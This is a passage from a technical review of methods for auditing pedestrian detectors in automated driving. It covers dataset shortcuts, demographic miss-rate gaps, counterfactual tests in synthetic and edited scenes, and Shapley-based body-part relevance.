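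Resolution matters because the reasonable subset's minimum height is 50 pixels, and the distance at which a person appears that tall depends on the camera. If one camera shows a 1.7-metre adult as 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, a camera with twice as many pixels across the same view shows the adult at that height at 68 metres. The subset then includes people twice as far away, who are more affected by haze and poor light. Crowding differs even more between datasets. Caltech averages about one person in every three images and CityPersons more than six per image, so a detector trained on Caltech was trained on few examples of overlapping bodies. Non-maximum suppression also deletes more correct boxes in a crowd.

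Camera height is harder to classify. On a level road, anything as high as the camera appears on the horizon. Nearly every standing adult's head is therefore above the horizon at any distance when the camera is 1.4 metres up, but below it, usually against the road, when the camera is 2.5 metres up on a lorry. A detector trained at the lower height might miss more pedestrians from the lorry because it learned where heads normally appear, which is an artefact of the vehicle that collected the data. It might also miss them because people look different from above, and the miss rate alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

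A cross-dataset score can also make a detector look safer than it is. The averaged miss rate depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, so it stays the same if every confidence score falls by half on the new images. A car that ignores boxes scoring below 0.5 would then miss many pedestrians that the metric counts as detected.

To find out whether a shortcut is responsible, an auditor should first remove differences in how the datasets were labelled and in the pedestrians they show. The same annotators could redraw a sample of boxes from both datasets under one rule, and the comparison could include only pedestrians of similar pixel height, visibility and crowding. If a gap remains, the auditor has to choose one possible shortcut, such as pale Californian pavements, and change only that in otherwise identical images. If a detector trained on Caltech stops detecting people when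 the pavement is darkened, it probably relies on pale pavement. The evidence would be stronger if a detector trained on CityPersons still detected the same people.

### Which properties go with missed pedestrians

Switching to another dataset changes many factors at once. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) instead studied variation within a dataset. They measured 21 properties of images and pedestrians and checked how recall, the share of pedestrians found, varied with each. They trained six networks on more than 200,000 synthetic images and five of them also on CityPersons, and excluded pedestrians more than 50 metres away.

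Many of the measurements are simple arithmetic on pixels. To measure edge strength, the researchers calculated how sharply the grey value changes at each pixel in the horizontal direction, $d_x$, and the vertical direction, $d_y$. They combined the two as

$$M = \sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}$$

and averaged the result over the image. For boundary edge strength, they averaged $M$ only over a narrow band along the person's outline. A black jacket in front of a dark building gives a low value. Contrast was the spread of grey values inside the box, and crowdedness the total overlap with other pedestrians' boxes. Distance came from lidar, and fog intensity from the simulator's records.

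The researchers counted a property as performance-limiting only if recall changed with it and the change did not simply follow the amount of data. If a detector does badly only at brightness levels that are rare in the dataset, for example, a lack of training examples is the more likely cause. Nine properties passed:

- occlusion
- distance
- height in pixels
- crowdedness
- edge strength in the whole image, along the person's boundary and in the background (three separate properties)
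- fog
- wetness of the street

Occlusion had the strongest effect. Image brightness and contrast did not pass.

The team made these judgements partly by looking at graphs, and the list is not very stable. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis by team member Smajić (2022), covers the same 21 properties but uses a different metric, designed around safety-relevant pedestrians. Smajić kept 16 properties, including all nine from the paper. His four most harmful include two that the paper had rejected, the box's aspect ratio and its entropy, a measure of how varied its pixels are. The evidence is firmer for the other two, occlusion and boundary edge strength, because both studies kept them.

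The result for boundary edges is the most interesting for a feature audit. If detectors miss people whose outlines fade into the background, they probably use the outline, which is a meaningful feature. But the evidence is only a correlation. A dark coat against a dark wall obscures the arms as well as the outline, and a distant person has fewer pixels as well as a fainter outline, so comparing the properties one at a time cannot show how much each contributes.

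### Age, gender and skin tone

Pixel measurements do not show who the missed pedestrians are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Two annotators added 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, and the study also used 3,513 existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K. All the labelled people were at least 50 pixels tall and fully or almost fully visible.

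These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors in the 2024 version of the paper.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap between adults and children was by far the largest, at 20 percentage points, and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. A better detector does not necessarily have a smaller gap. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, so it missed children about five times as often. PRNet, the weakest detector overall, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children.

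Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians, about 3%, were children, so they had little effect on Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate of about 5.8%. Outside a school where half the pedestrians are children, the same miss rates for adults and children would give an overall rate of nearly 16%. A safety case for a route past that school would have to use the separate rates. The night-time rate for children is rough because it is based on only about 70 children. Cascade R-CNN missed 34% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%.

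Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are small, having found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. Size is a plausible cause, but this finding does not establish it, since distant adults have small boxes too. A better test would compare children and adults of equal pixel height, for example a 1.1-metre child at 20 metres and a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. If the miss rates match, size explains the gap. If children are still missed more often, the training data may have included too few of them for the detector to recognise their proportions. The detector may also have learned to rely on something that usually accompanies adults, or it may delete a child's box when the child holds a parent's hand. Even if size explains the whole gap, the child at 20 metres is still in more danger than an adult at the same distance.

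The researchers checked whether the small number of children distorted their result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap persisted. But removing adults at random should leave the adult miss rate roughly unchanged, and the same 591 children remained throughout. The check therefore can't show whether a shortage of children in the training data contributed to the gap. Testing that would require retraining a detector with more children and repeating the comparison at equal pixel heights.

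The gender gap appears almost entirely at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. Body size is a poor explanation on its own, because men and women differ in size just as much by day, when the average gap was only 0.1 points. Low contrast seems more promising, although the gap was largest in images of medium contrast and did not steadily widen as contrast fell. Contrast could still be the cause, because the measure covered the whole image and not the difference between a person and the background. Clothing could also be responsible, either because it reflects less light or because the detectors learned to expect a different silhouette. To separate these explanations, annotators would have to label clothing and measure the contrast along each person's outline.

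The 2024 version of the study found no significant average difference in detection by skin tone. The gap was 0.4 points in favour of dark-skinned people, though three of the four general detectors missed significantly more light-skinned people, by 2 to 4 points. The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*, which covered the study's earlier results, had reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people, and attributed this largely to training images with too few dark-skinned people. The 2024 result covers only 789 dark-skinned pedestrians from one country, so it cannot show that detectors work equally well for all skin tones everywhere, but the earlier figure should no longer be cited as the study's finding.

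### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

Subgroup tests can only compare groups that are labelled. These results would therefore not reveal a problem with the workwear that nearly all the cars failed on in ADAC's night test, because a road worker in reflective trousers counts simply as an adult. Researchers can add labels, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) does for pose and occlusion, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Nine yes-or-no attributes, taken singly and in pairs, give 162 groups.

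Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple automated the search with *GH-ESD* (2025). The method first prompts a language model to list conditions under which a detector might fail, such as a bicycle at night. A second model that can interpret images describes sampled objects, and the language model turns recurring details into more conditions. The image model then scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises, which filters out many groups on which the detector seemed weak only by chance.

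The researchers tested this on about 12,000 images, of which 3,769 came from KITTI, a driving dataset. The rest were everyday photographs and pictures of faces. Experts had examined the errors of several detectors and defined 21 weak groups, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. Of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each group, an average of 73% belonged to the group, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. This figure combines all three image sources and many kinds of object, so it does not show how well the method would find weak groups of pedestrians on the road. The benchmark was also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed every error outside the 21 groups.

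The method scored 62% using only the conditions that the language model proposed from general knowledge, and 21% using only those drawn from the images. An auditor looking for shortcuts would most need the conditions drawn from the images, because dataset artefacts are often things that nobody would guess from general knowledge. The benchmark may exaggerate the difference in scores, because human experts defined the groups and probably chose ones that sounded plausible.

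Automatic labels bring errors of their own. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, let safety experts choose the attributes, used an image model called CLIP to label them and then searched the combinations for high error rates. Suppose a detector misses 60% of people in hats and 10% of everybody else. If only half the people whom CLIP labels as wearing hats really do so, the apparent miss rate for hats is

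$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 35\%.$$

The researchers correct for this by having people check 60 samples per attribute. In a test on photographs of celebrities, a network failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%.

The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but the researchers found that this is not always true. The assumption is likely to fail in street scenes. In earlier work they cite, CLIP labelled pedestrians less reliably than portraits because of difficult poses, poor light and occlusion, which also cause detectors to miss people.

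A detector may also score poorly on a group of images because the annotations are bad. Experts used *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for finding such weak groups, to examine 13 of them for a car detector. The group with the most missed cars showed streets where cars overlapped, and poor labelling was the likely cause. An auditor therefore has to look at the images in a group before attributing its errors to the detector.

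A search cannot find a group that is missing from the images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the coverage of the dataset. If a dataset contains three people in reflective workwear and the detector misses all of them, three examples are too few to test whether this is a pattern. Testing it would require more images of road workers at night, either photographed or created.

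## Changing one property at a time in synthetic and edited scenes

With synthetic or edited images, an auditor can show a detector the same street twice and change only the pedestrian's jacket. Any difference in detection must then come from the jacket or from how the software drew it. Photographs of different people rarely isolate the jacket's effect, because the people also stand in different places and in different light.

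### The KI Absicherung project

Several of the studies below came from KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. It aimed to produce a method for building safety cases for AI functions in cars, which the partners developed on pedestrian detection. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), the project had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million from the German government. Volkswagen led it, and the other partners included BMW, Bosch, Continental, Intel and several universities and research institutes.

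The partners generated many street scenes themselves. Rendering software already has the position of every object, so it can label each one exactly. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) describes one such dataset, with boxes and pixel-level labels for all images, and poses and labelled body parts for some. The team designed some of the scenes to cover particular safety-relevant properties systematically.

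*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes a second dataset from the project, which has very detailed labels for visibility. One sample entry is for a person 70 metres away whose body would cover 315 pixels if nothing stood in front of it. Only six of those pixels are visible, so the entry gives an occlusion of 98%. The entry also identifies the object in the way and records the person's contrast and brightness. Someone annotating a photograph would have to guess most of these details.

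### Tests in a simulator

Another part of the project produced clothing labels. In *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations*, Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila (2021) used the open driving simulator *CARLA* (2017), which could mark the pixels that showed pedestrians but could not tell one pedestrian from another. The researchers added a virtual sensor that sends rays from the car and records the first pedestrian they hit. This identifies the pedestrian's 3D model, which determines the person's gender, age group, skin colour, shirt colour and trouser colour.

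They then trained a network called DeepLabv3+ on 7,394 images from a small simulated town. The network performs semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For each pedestrian, the researchers calculated the IoU between the pixels the network labelled as a pedestrian and the pixels that really showed one. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

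In the first test, they moved one pedestrian to different positions between 10 and 35 metres ahead of the car and up to 7 metres to the side. As expected, the IoU was higher when the pedestrian was closer. But it dropped when the pedestrian was 6 or 7 metres to the right, without a matching drop on the left. The researchers suggest that the grass there may be responsible, since pedestrians in the training images mostly walked on pavements and crossings. If so, the network had learned a shortcut based on context. However, moving the pedestrian also changes the rest of the background and the viewing angle. A better test would leave the pedestrian in place and replace the grass with paving.

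In the second test, the researchers placed each of the simulator's 26 pedestrian models 12 metres straight ahead, on the same street and in the same light. The scores still differed. How often a model appeared in the training data did not explain the differences well. Model 8 scored about as well as model 26 despite appearing much less often, and model 12, a child, scored lower than model 26 despite appearing about equally often. The child models are about half as tall as the adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance, and the researchers think this accounts for most of the apparent effect of age.

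This test swapped one pedestrian model for another, which changed height, face and outfit all at once. The researchers could have isolated height by shrinking an adult model to the size of a child.

They also repeated the second test at night. Every model scored lower, and the IoU for children was consistently below 5%. The training images all showed daytime scenes, so this result is weak evidence of how a network that has also trained on night scenes would perform.

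### Separating a cause from a correlation

Rendering new scenes for every question takes a lot of computing. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, instead searched existing images for pedestrians who were nearly alike in everything except the property under test. They used the same simulated training images, with measurements for 24,424 pedestrians. Pedestrian models 9 and 23 had the lowest average IoU. Either these models were hard to recognise, or they just appeared in difficult positions more often.

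The comparison between model 4, which had one of the highest scores, and model 9 shows how the method works.

1. Calculate the ordinary difference in mean IoU, $\Delta_{\text{con}} = \mu[P(X)] - \mu[P(Y)]$. Here $X$ is the set of pedestrians with model 4, $Y$ the set with model 9, $P$ a pedestrian's IoU and $\mu$ the mean. The result was 0.163.
2. Describe every pedestrian by five numbers: distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, area of the box and horizontal position in the image. Rescale each number to run from 0 to 1.
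3. For each pedestrian in the smaller set, find the pedestrian in the other set whose five numbers are closest, measured as a straight-line distance in five dimensions.
4. Discard any pair that is more than 0.2 apart.
5. Average the differences in IoU within the remaining pairs. This gives the matched difference, $\Delta_{\text{cf}}$, which was 0.009.

The gap between models 4 and 9 almost disappeared after matching, so it came mainly from where and how they appeared. A gap that remains after matching is more likely to come from the model itself. The table compares both weak models with the four strongest.

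| Strong model | Lead over model 9 | After matching | Lead over model 23 | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that model 23 is probably a weakness in itself but model 9 is not, although about a third of model 9's gap to model 8 remained. More training images of model 23 might therefore help, while more images of model 9 probably would not.

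A further check supports the conclusion about model 9. Model 4 pedestrians that had been paired with model 9 had a mean IoU of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the other model 4 pedestrians. Model 4, the strong model, therefore also did badly in the kinds of position where model 9 usually appeared.

The evidence about model 23 is weaker because matching controls only for the five measured properties. Brightness, pose and background were not among them, and any of these could explain the remaining gap. Even if the model itself is the cause, we cannot tell from this result whether its clothes or its shape matter.

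Matching can also remove an effect that an auditor cares about. If the system detects a pedestrian model of a child poorly, for instance, matching on pixel count hides the disadvantage of being small, and the method may not identify the model as a cause of the poor detection.

The study also excluded every pedestrian with an IoU of zero, meaning those the network missed completely, and it scored the network on the same images used to train it. It therefore demonstrates well how to test a suspected cause, but it is poor evidence about why detectors miss pedestrians on the road.

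### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An auditor who can render new scenes doesn't need to search for scenes that nearly match. For example, the auditor could render each of 1,000 scenes twice, once with the pedestrian in a plain coat and once with the pedestrian in a patterned one, and run a pedestrian detector on both versions.

| | Found in patterned coat | Missed in patterned coat |
|---|---|---|
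| Found in plain coat | 840 | 60 |
| Missed in plain coat | 20 | 80 |

The detector lost 60 pedestrians after the change and gained 20. In the other 920 pairs the result was the same both times, so they give no information about which coat is worse. If neither coat were worse overall, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the 80 changes would split roughly into 40 and 40. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from this. Without a continuity correction, the statistic is

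$$\frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20} = 20.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more only about eight times in a million. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had photographed 1,000 people in plain coats and a different 1,000 in patterned ones, and got the same totals, the usual test for two separate groups would have given only about 7.6.

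The statistic does not measure the size of the effect. The miss rate rose from 10% to 14%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 2.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

The statistic also doesn't measure how much the detector depends on clothing. With 40 lost detections and 40 new ones, it would be zero, even though changing the coat had changed whether the detector found 80 people. An auditor should therefore report both counts.

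The test also does not explain why detection is worse with the patterned coat. The pattern may break up the outline, or the coat may be closer in brightness to the background. Another set of pairs, with a plain coat of the same average brightness, would help distinguish these explanations. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs made from 20 human models on ten streets contain much less information than a thousand independent pairs, so the true uncertainty would be larger than the calculated one.

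### Editing real photographs

Editing a photograph changes the pedestrian but keeps the real street, light and camera. Some methods search for the edit automatically. OCTET, from the car supplier Valeo's AI research laboratory, Valeo.ai, starts with a model's decision and searches for a change to the scene that would reverse it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, gives the example of asking how a scene would have to differ for the car to keep driving instead of stopping. An earlier method, STEEX, could change a scene's style but not its layout, while OCTET can also move objects.

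Such a search could reveal a dependence that no auditor had thought to test. For example, if moving a pedestrian from the pavement to the grass reversed the decision, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a shortcut. But because the search is designed to find reversed decisions, a single one may be a fluke. The auditor would still have to make the same change in many other images and count the detections lost and gained.

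General image editors can change a photograph according to a written instruction, such as "make the jacket red", but they are imprecise. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) compares several on full-body photographs of people. Qwen-Image-Edit tended to change too much and sometimes cropped the picture, while Flux.1-Kontext-Dev often failed to change the person's age or gender. The paper's own method kept the pose, clothing and background more stable. However, the comparison relies on example images, and pedestrians in driving images are usually much smaller than the people in these photographs.

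Software can catch some of these errors. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses edited images to test models that answer questions about pictures. Its software outlines the object named in the editing instruction, then compares colours, edges and local structure before and after the edit. To pass, an edit must change enough inside the outline and very little outside it. If the edit were meant to change a pedestrian's jacket, this check would catch an altered pavement but miss an unnaturally smooth texture on the new jacket, because it requires the area inside the outline to change.

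A control edit can deal with this problem. The auditor uses the editor to replace the plain coat with another plain coat of the same colour, then counts the losses and gains again. If the perception system loses 55 pedestrians and gains 20 after the control edit, the net loss is 35, so most of the net loss of 40 in the worked example comes from the editing rather than the pattern.

Generating whole pedestrians gives the auditor even more freedom but introduces other regularities. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) describes images generated to train software to recognise attributes such as short skirts. The prompts specified a single pedestrian in the centre of the picture, with no part of the body cropped or hidden. That suits learning about clothes, but in a detector's training or test data it would be an artefact, since real pedestrians often step out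 from behind parked cars.

### Whether the results hold for real images

The main objection to all these tests is that a detector may respond to something peculiar to artificial images. Grau and Hagn show that this can easily happen in training, because synthetic datasets usually reuse a limited number of 3D human models and a network can learn to recognise those models in particular. They trained segmentation networks on synthetic scenes and tested them on real street photographs. The networks recognised people better as the number of different human models grew, and with all of VALERIE22 they came within about 1% of a network trained on the real dataset. Adding more images of the same human models was not an effective substitute.

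One batch of SynPeDS made the overall results worse, and Grau and Hagn report that it had introduced a strong bias in how pedestrians were distributed. *SynPeDS* does not claim to be complete or free of bias. The comparison also suggests that resemblance to a real dataset is a poor predictor of how useful synthetic data is for training. The project designed SynPeDS to look like the real Cityscapes dataset, but networks trained on VALERIE22 did better on Cityscapes.

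These results concern networks trained on synthetic images and then applied to real ones. An audit usually does the reverse, testing a detector trained on real images with synthetic ones, so good results from synthetic training do not prove that the audit is valid. The 2021 CARLA study avoided the gap between synthetic and real images by training and testing in the same simulator, but this means its findings describe a network that no car would use. In their 2025 work on automatic labels, Gannamaneni and colleagues warned that generated test images could introduce their own biases.

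One reply is to compare effects instead of absolute scores. Suppose a detector misses 10% of real pedestrians in plain coats and 14% in patterned ones, while in rendered scenes it misses 25% and 29%. The miss rates are too high in the rendered scenes, but the effect of the coat is still 4 percentage points, because the rendering flaws raise both rates by the same amount.

The effects of rendering cancel out only if rendering does not change how much the coat matters. If a detector is barely confident about any rendered person, a small change will make it miss many of them, and the effect will look too large. If it already misses almost everyone, as with the children in the CARLA night test, a change of clothes can reduce detections only slightly, and the effect will look too small. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to real images than its size.

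Even the direction of a measured effect can be wrong if the renderer leaves out the relevant physics. Grau and Hagn note that game engines typically store only 8 bits per colour channel, or 256 levels of brightness. In such an image, a reflective strip like those in the IIHS tests may look no brighter than a white shirt. VALERIE22's renderer calculates a much wider range of brightness and then simulates the camera's exposure, noise and blur. An auditor studying reflective clothing would need at least this, plus realistic headlamps and fabric.

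The other response is to check the artificial images against real ones. A method by Rosenzweig and others, cited by Gannamaneni and colleagues, generates images from labels to create paired datasets for testing networks trained on real data. If the network makes different mistakes on a real scene and its artificial counterpart, tests on the artificial images are hard to trust. *CARLA2Real* (2024) offers an easier check by exporting each simulator frame before and after software makes it look more realistic. A clothing effect that appears in both versions is unlikely to come from the simulator's graphics alone, though the software that adds realism may introduce artefacts too.

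The most convincing check is to photograph the same people at the same kerb in both coats. If the real effect were as large as in the worked example, an auditor would need roughly 360 pairs of photographs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is manageable for one or two properties but not for dozens, so it would be sensible to screen many properties in rendered scenes and then photograph pairs for those with the largest effects. Until the photographs have been tested, a safety case could include the rendered result as a reason to investigate patterned coats, but not as an estimate of how many people wearing them the car will miss.

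## Hiding body parts and inserting image patches

Paired images can show that a patterned coat affects detection, but only if an auditor thinks to test coats. An auditor can also test an image piece by piece. Hiding a pedestrian's head or legs tests whether the detector relies on them. Pasting a patch of scenery into an empty street tests whether something other than a person is enough to trigger a detection.

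### Sharing a score between body parts

Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.9 when the head and legs are both visible, 0.5 when only the head is visible, 0.3 when only the legs are, and 0.1 when neither is. The head's contribution depends on whether the legs are visible: it adds 0.4 without them and 0.6 with them. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide this kind of joint result among players who cooperate in a game. A body part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the confidence over every order in which the parts could appear.

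| Order of appearance | Gain from the head | Gain from the legs |
|---|---|---|
| Head, then legs | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Legs, then head | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two averages add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For a set $N$ of $k$ parts, part $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

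Here $S$ is a set of parts already visible, and $v(S)$ is the detector's score when only those parts are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

These averages, 0.5 and 0.3, can mislead a safety engineer. They do not show that, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, this detector misses the pedestrian when the head is hidden and only just detects them when the legs are hidden. They also leave out the confidence of 0.1 that remains when both parts are hidden, which must come from the rest of the image, including whatever covers the body. If that remainder were 0.6, the detector would report a pedestrian with neither part visible, and an auditor looking for shortcuts should worry about that more than about its reliance on the head.

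### From pixels to body parts

Computing exact Shapley values for $k$ parts requires running the detector on $2^k$ images, one for every combination of visible and hidden parts. This rules out treating every pixel as a part, because a pedestrian 80 pixels tall and 30 wide covers 2,400 pixels, and $2^{2400}$ has 723 digits.

KernelSHAP, a common approximation, runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a linear equation in which each part's coefficient estimates its Shapley value. The fit gives more weight to combinations with very few or very many parts visible. With six parts, for example, a combination that shows one part gets six times the weight of one that shows three. KernelSHAP is practical for small models with few inputs, but an image has so many inputs that the method needs far more samples, each requiring another pass through a large network. Hiding a single pixel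 also has a negligible effect on the score.

*Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection* (Günder, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses body parts as the units. BodyPix, a network trained to label the human body, outlines up to 24 parts, which the researchers merge into coarser sets. The coarsest set is the face, torso, two arms and two legs. The times below assume that a detector takes 50 milliseconds per image.

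| Number of parts | Possible combinations | Time to run all of them for one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 9.7 days |
| 14 | 16,384 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 3 seconds |

The researchers also had to reduce the detector's boxes and confidence scores to one number. They found the box that best matched the annotation and multiplied its confidence by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area the two boxes share divided by the sum of their areas. For example, two boxes with an IoU of 0.6 have a Dice coefficient of 0.75, so a confidence of 0.8 gives a final score of 0.6.

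This score mixes recognition with the position of the box. If hiding the lower legs makes the detector draw its box around the upper three-quarters of the body, the Dice coefficient falls to 0.86 even if the confidence stays the same. The legs are then scored as somewhat important for recognition, although the detector recognised the person just as well without them.

### A cheaper way to sample

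Günder and colleagues also developed a sampling method in which a body part can be partly visible. Each part gets a presence value between 0, where only the covering shows, and 1, where only the original pixels show. The values come from a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.1, which puts about 55% of them above 0.9 and 22% below 0.1. The other 23% produce semi-transparent parts. An ordinary linear regression of the detector's score on the presence values then gives each part's relevance.

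The researchers chose an average presence of 67% because the detector often finds nobody when most of the body is hidden. The score is then zero, which gives little information about which part matters.

The results resemble Shapley values but are not the same. In the example with the head and legs, an average presence of two-thirds would give the head 0.53 and the legs 0.33, assuming the score rises evenly as a part becomes visible. These add up to 0.87, more than the total gain of 0.8, because the method gives more weight to what a part adds when the other parts are visible.

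### The torso and the face

Günder and colleagues tested a RetinaNet detector trained on EuroCity Persons. They selected the dataset's 100 pedestrians with the largest boxes and excluded two that BodyPix could not properly outline, leaving 98. For each pedestrian, they estimated relevance from 8 images, then 16, and so on up to 4,096. They did this for both sampling methods, sets of 6 and 14 parts, and two ways of hiding a part. At the largest sample size, each of these settings takes about 400,000 runs of the detector.

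The torso and the face mattered most in all the experiments. The Beta method's scores were already stable at 64 images per pedestrian. KernelSHAP needed more, and the researchers doubt that its scores always converged. Calculating the Shapley values exactly takes 16,384 images for 14 body parts but only 64 for six, so the Beta method needs far fewer images with 14 parts and no fewer with six.

Stable scores may still be wrong. The researchers point out that nobody knows the true explanation of a detection, so they used KernelSHAP's results as their standard of comparison.

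The torso may have scored highest partly because hiding it removes many more pixels than hiding a hand. Size does not explain the face's high score. But these were the largest pedestrians in the dataset, and their faces were unusually clear. A distant pedestrian's face may be only a few pixels wide, so the detector may have to rely on other evidence. BodyPix works poorly on distant pedestrians. It also cannot tell people in a group apart, so hiding one person's torso hides everybody's.

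Simulated scenes with labelled body parts, such as some of those in *SynPeDS*, avoid both problems. In the later conference version, *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking*, Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied the method to CARLA simulator data and proposed using it to compare detectors. The method needs only a detector's inputs and outputs, so it works on networks with quite different designs.

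For a safety case, a high score for the torso is a reason to test the system on people whose torsos are hidden, such as someone carrying a large box or standing behind a parked car.

### When the covering changes the score

A digital image cannot have a hole in it, so hiding a pedestrian's torso means replacing it with something else, such as a block of coloured noise. The resulting figure looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because of the noise rather than because the torso is missing.

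Günder and colleagues covered body parts in three ways: with noise in the colours of the rest of the image, with noise in the colours of the neighbouring regions, and with inpainting, which uses existing software to fill the gap to match its surroundings. Their main experiment compared the first kind of noise with inpainting. The torso and the face scored highest with both methods, but the torso's score was clearly higher with noise than with inpainting.

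A plausible reason is that inpainting between a jacket's sleeves restores some of the jacket, while noise adds a texture that no jacket has. Inpainting would then understate the torso's importance, and noise would overstate it. In any case, the ranking of these two parts is better supported than the size of their scores. An auditor who wants to rely on the size should also put the same noise, in the same shape, on the wall beside the pedestrian. If the score still falls, the noise itself is having an effect.

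*Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (Galdi and Giot, 2026) uses a simpler covering, a rectangle filled with the average colour of the area it hides. The paper tests a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector on drone footage of university campuses.

| Hidden part of the box | Average precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 57.4% |
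| Head (top eighth) | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| Lower half | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| Upper half | 35.3% | 30.2% |

(Average precision cannot exceed recall if both describe the same set of boxes, so the exact figures need checking. Both columns do put the parts in the same order.)

The upper and lower halves cover equal areas, so the size of the rectangle cannot explain why hiding the upper half reduced the detector's performance so much more. Heat maps of the same detector nevertheless highlighted the legs. The study used only one kind of covering. A drone also views people from above, which makes their legs look shorter and hides their faces, so the result may not hold for a camera behind a windscreen.

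Hiding the head alone made little difference here, although the face was one of the two most relevant parts in the other study. The different camera and detector may explain this, but it may also be that the detector can use one body part when another is hidden. For example, a detector might give 0.9 to anyone with a visible head or torso and 0.1 to anyone with neither. Hiding only one of the two would not change the score, but the Shapley method would assign 0.4 to each. Tests that hide one part at a time therefore underestimate a part's importance when another part provides the same evidence.

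*Beyond Overall Accuracy* studies real obstructions instead of artificial covering. Using photographs of 194,909 pedestrians with labels for 17 body points, it compares miss rates when each point is visible and when it is hidden. Detectors missed pedestrians more often when lower-body joints were hidden than when upper-body joints or facial points were. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate of ALFNet, one of eight detectors tested, was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden and about 16 points higher when the left shoulder was hidden. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the differences were about 9 points for the ankle and 8 for the shoulder.

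This is weak evidence against the torso's importance, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles probably hides their knees too. The labels also count an eye as hidden when a person faces away, even though nothing covers the head. A simulator could combine the advantages of both approaches by placing a hedge or a bin in front of one body part at a time and keeping everything else the same.

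### Scenery that passes for a car

Hiding body parts does not show what else could trigger a detection. Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues looked for such triggers in *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), part of the KI Absicherung project. Their example from driving is a patch of building windows that a network mistakes for part of a car. They tested only the car class, and their networks classified images as containing a car or not, without drawing boxes.

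The study used A2D2, a collection of 41,277 street images from Audi, but left out images in which cars covered only a tiny area. It examined a ResNet-50 as a black box, using only the network's outputs. The network classified 97.5% of the test images correctly.

To find out what might mislead the first network, they trained a second one, a BagNet, on the same images. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately, then averages the scores to reach a decision. The patches were 17 by 17 pixels in images of 100 by 160. Because the BagNet combines patches only by averaging, the scores show exactly how much each patch contributed. It was right 97.0% of the time, so small patches without any overall outline were almost enough for this task.

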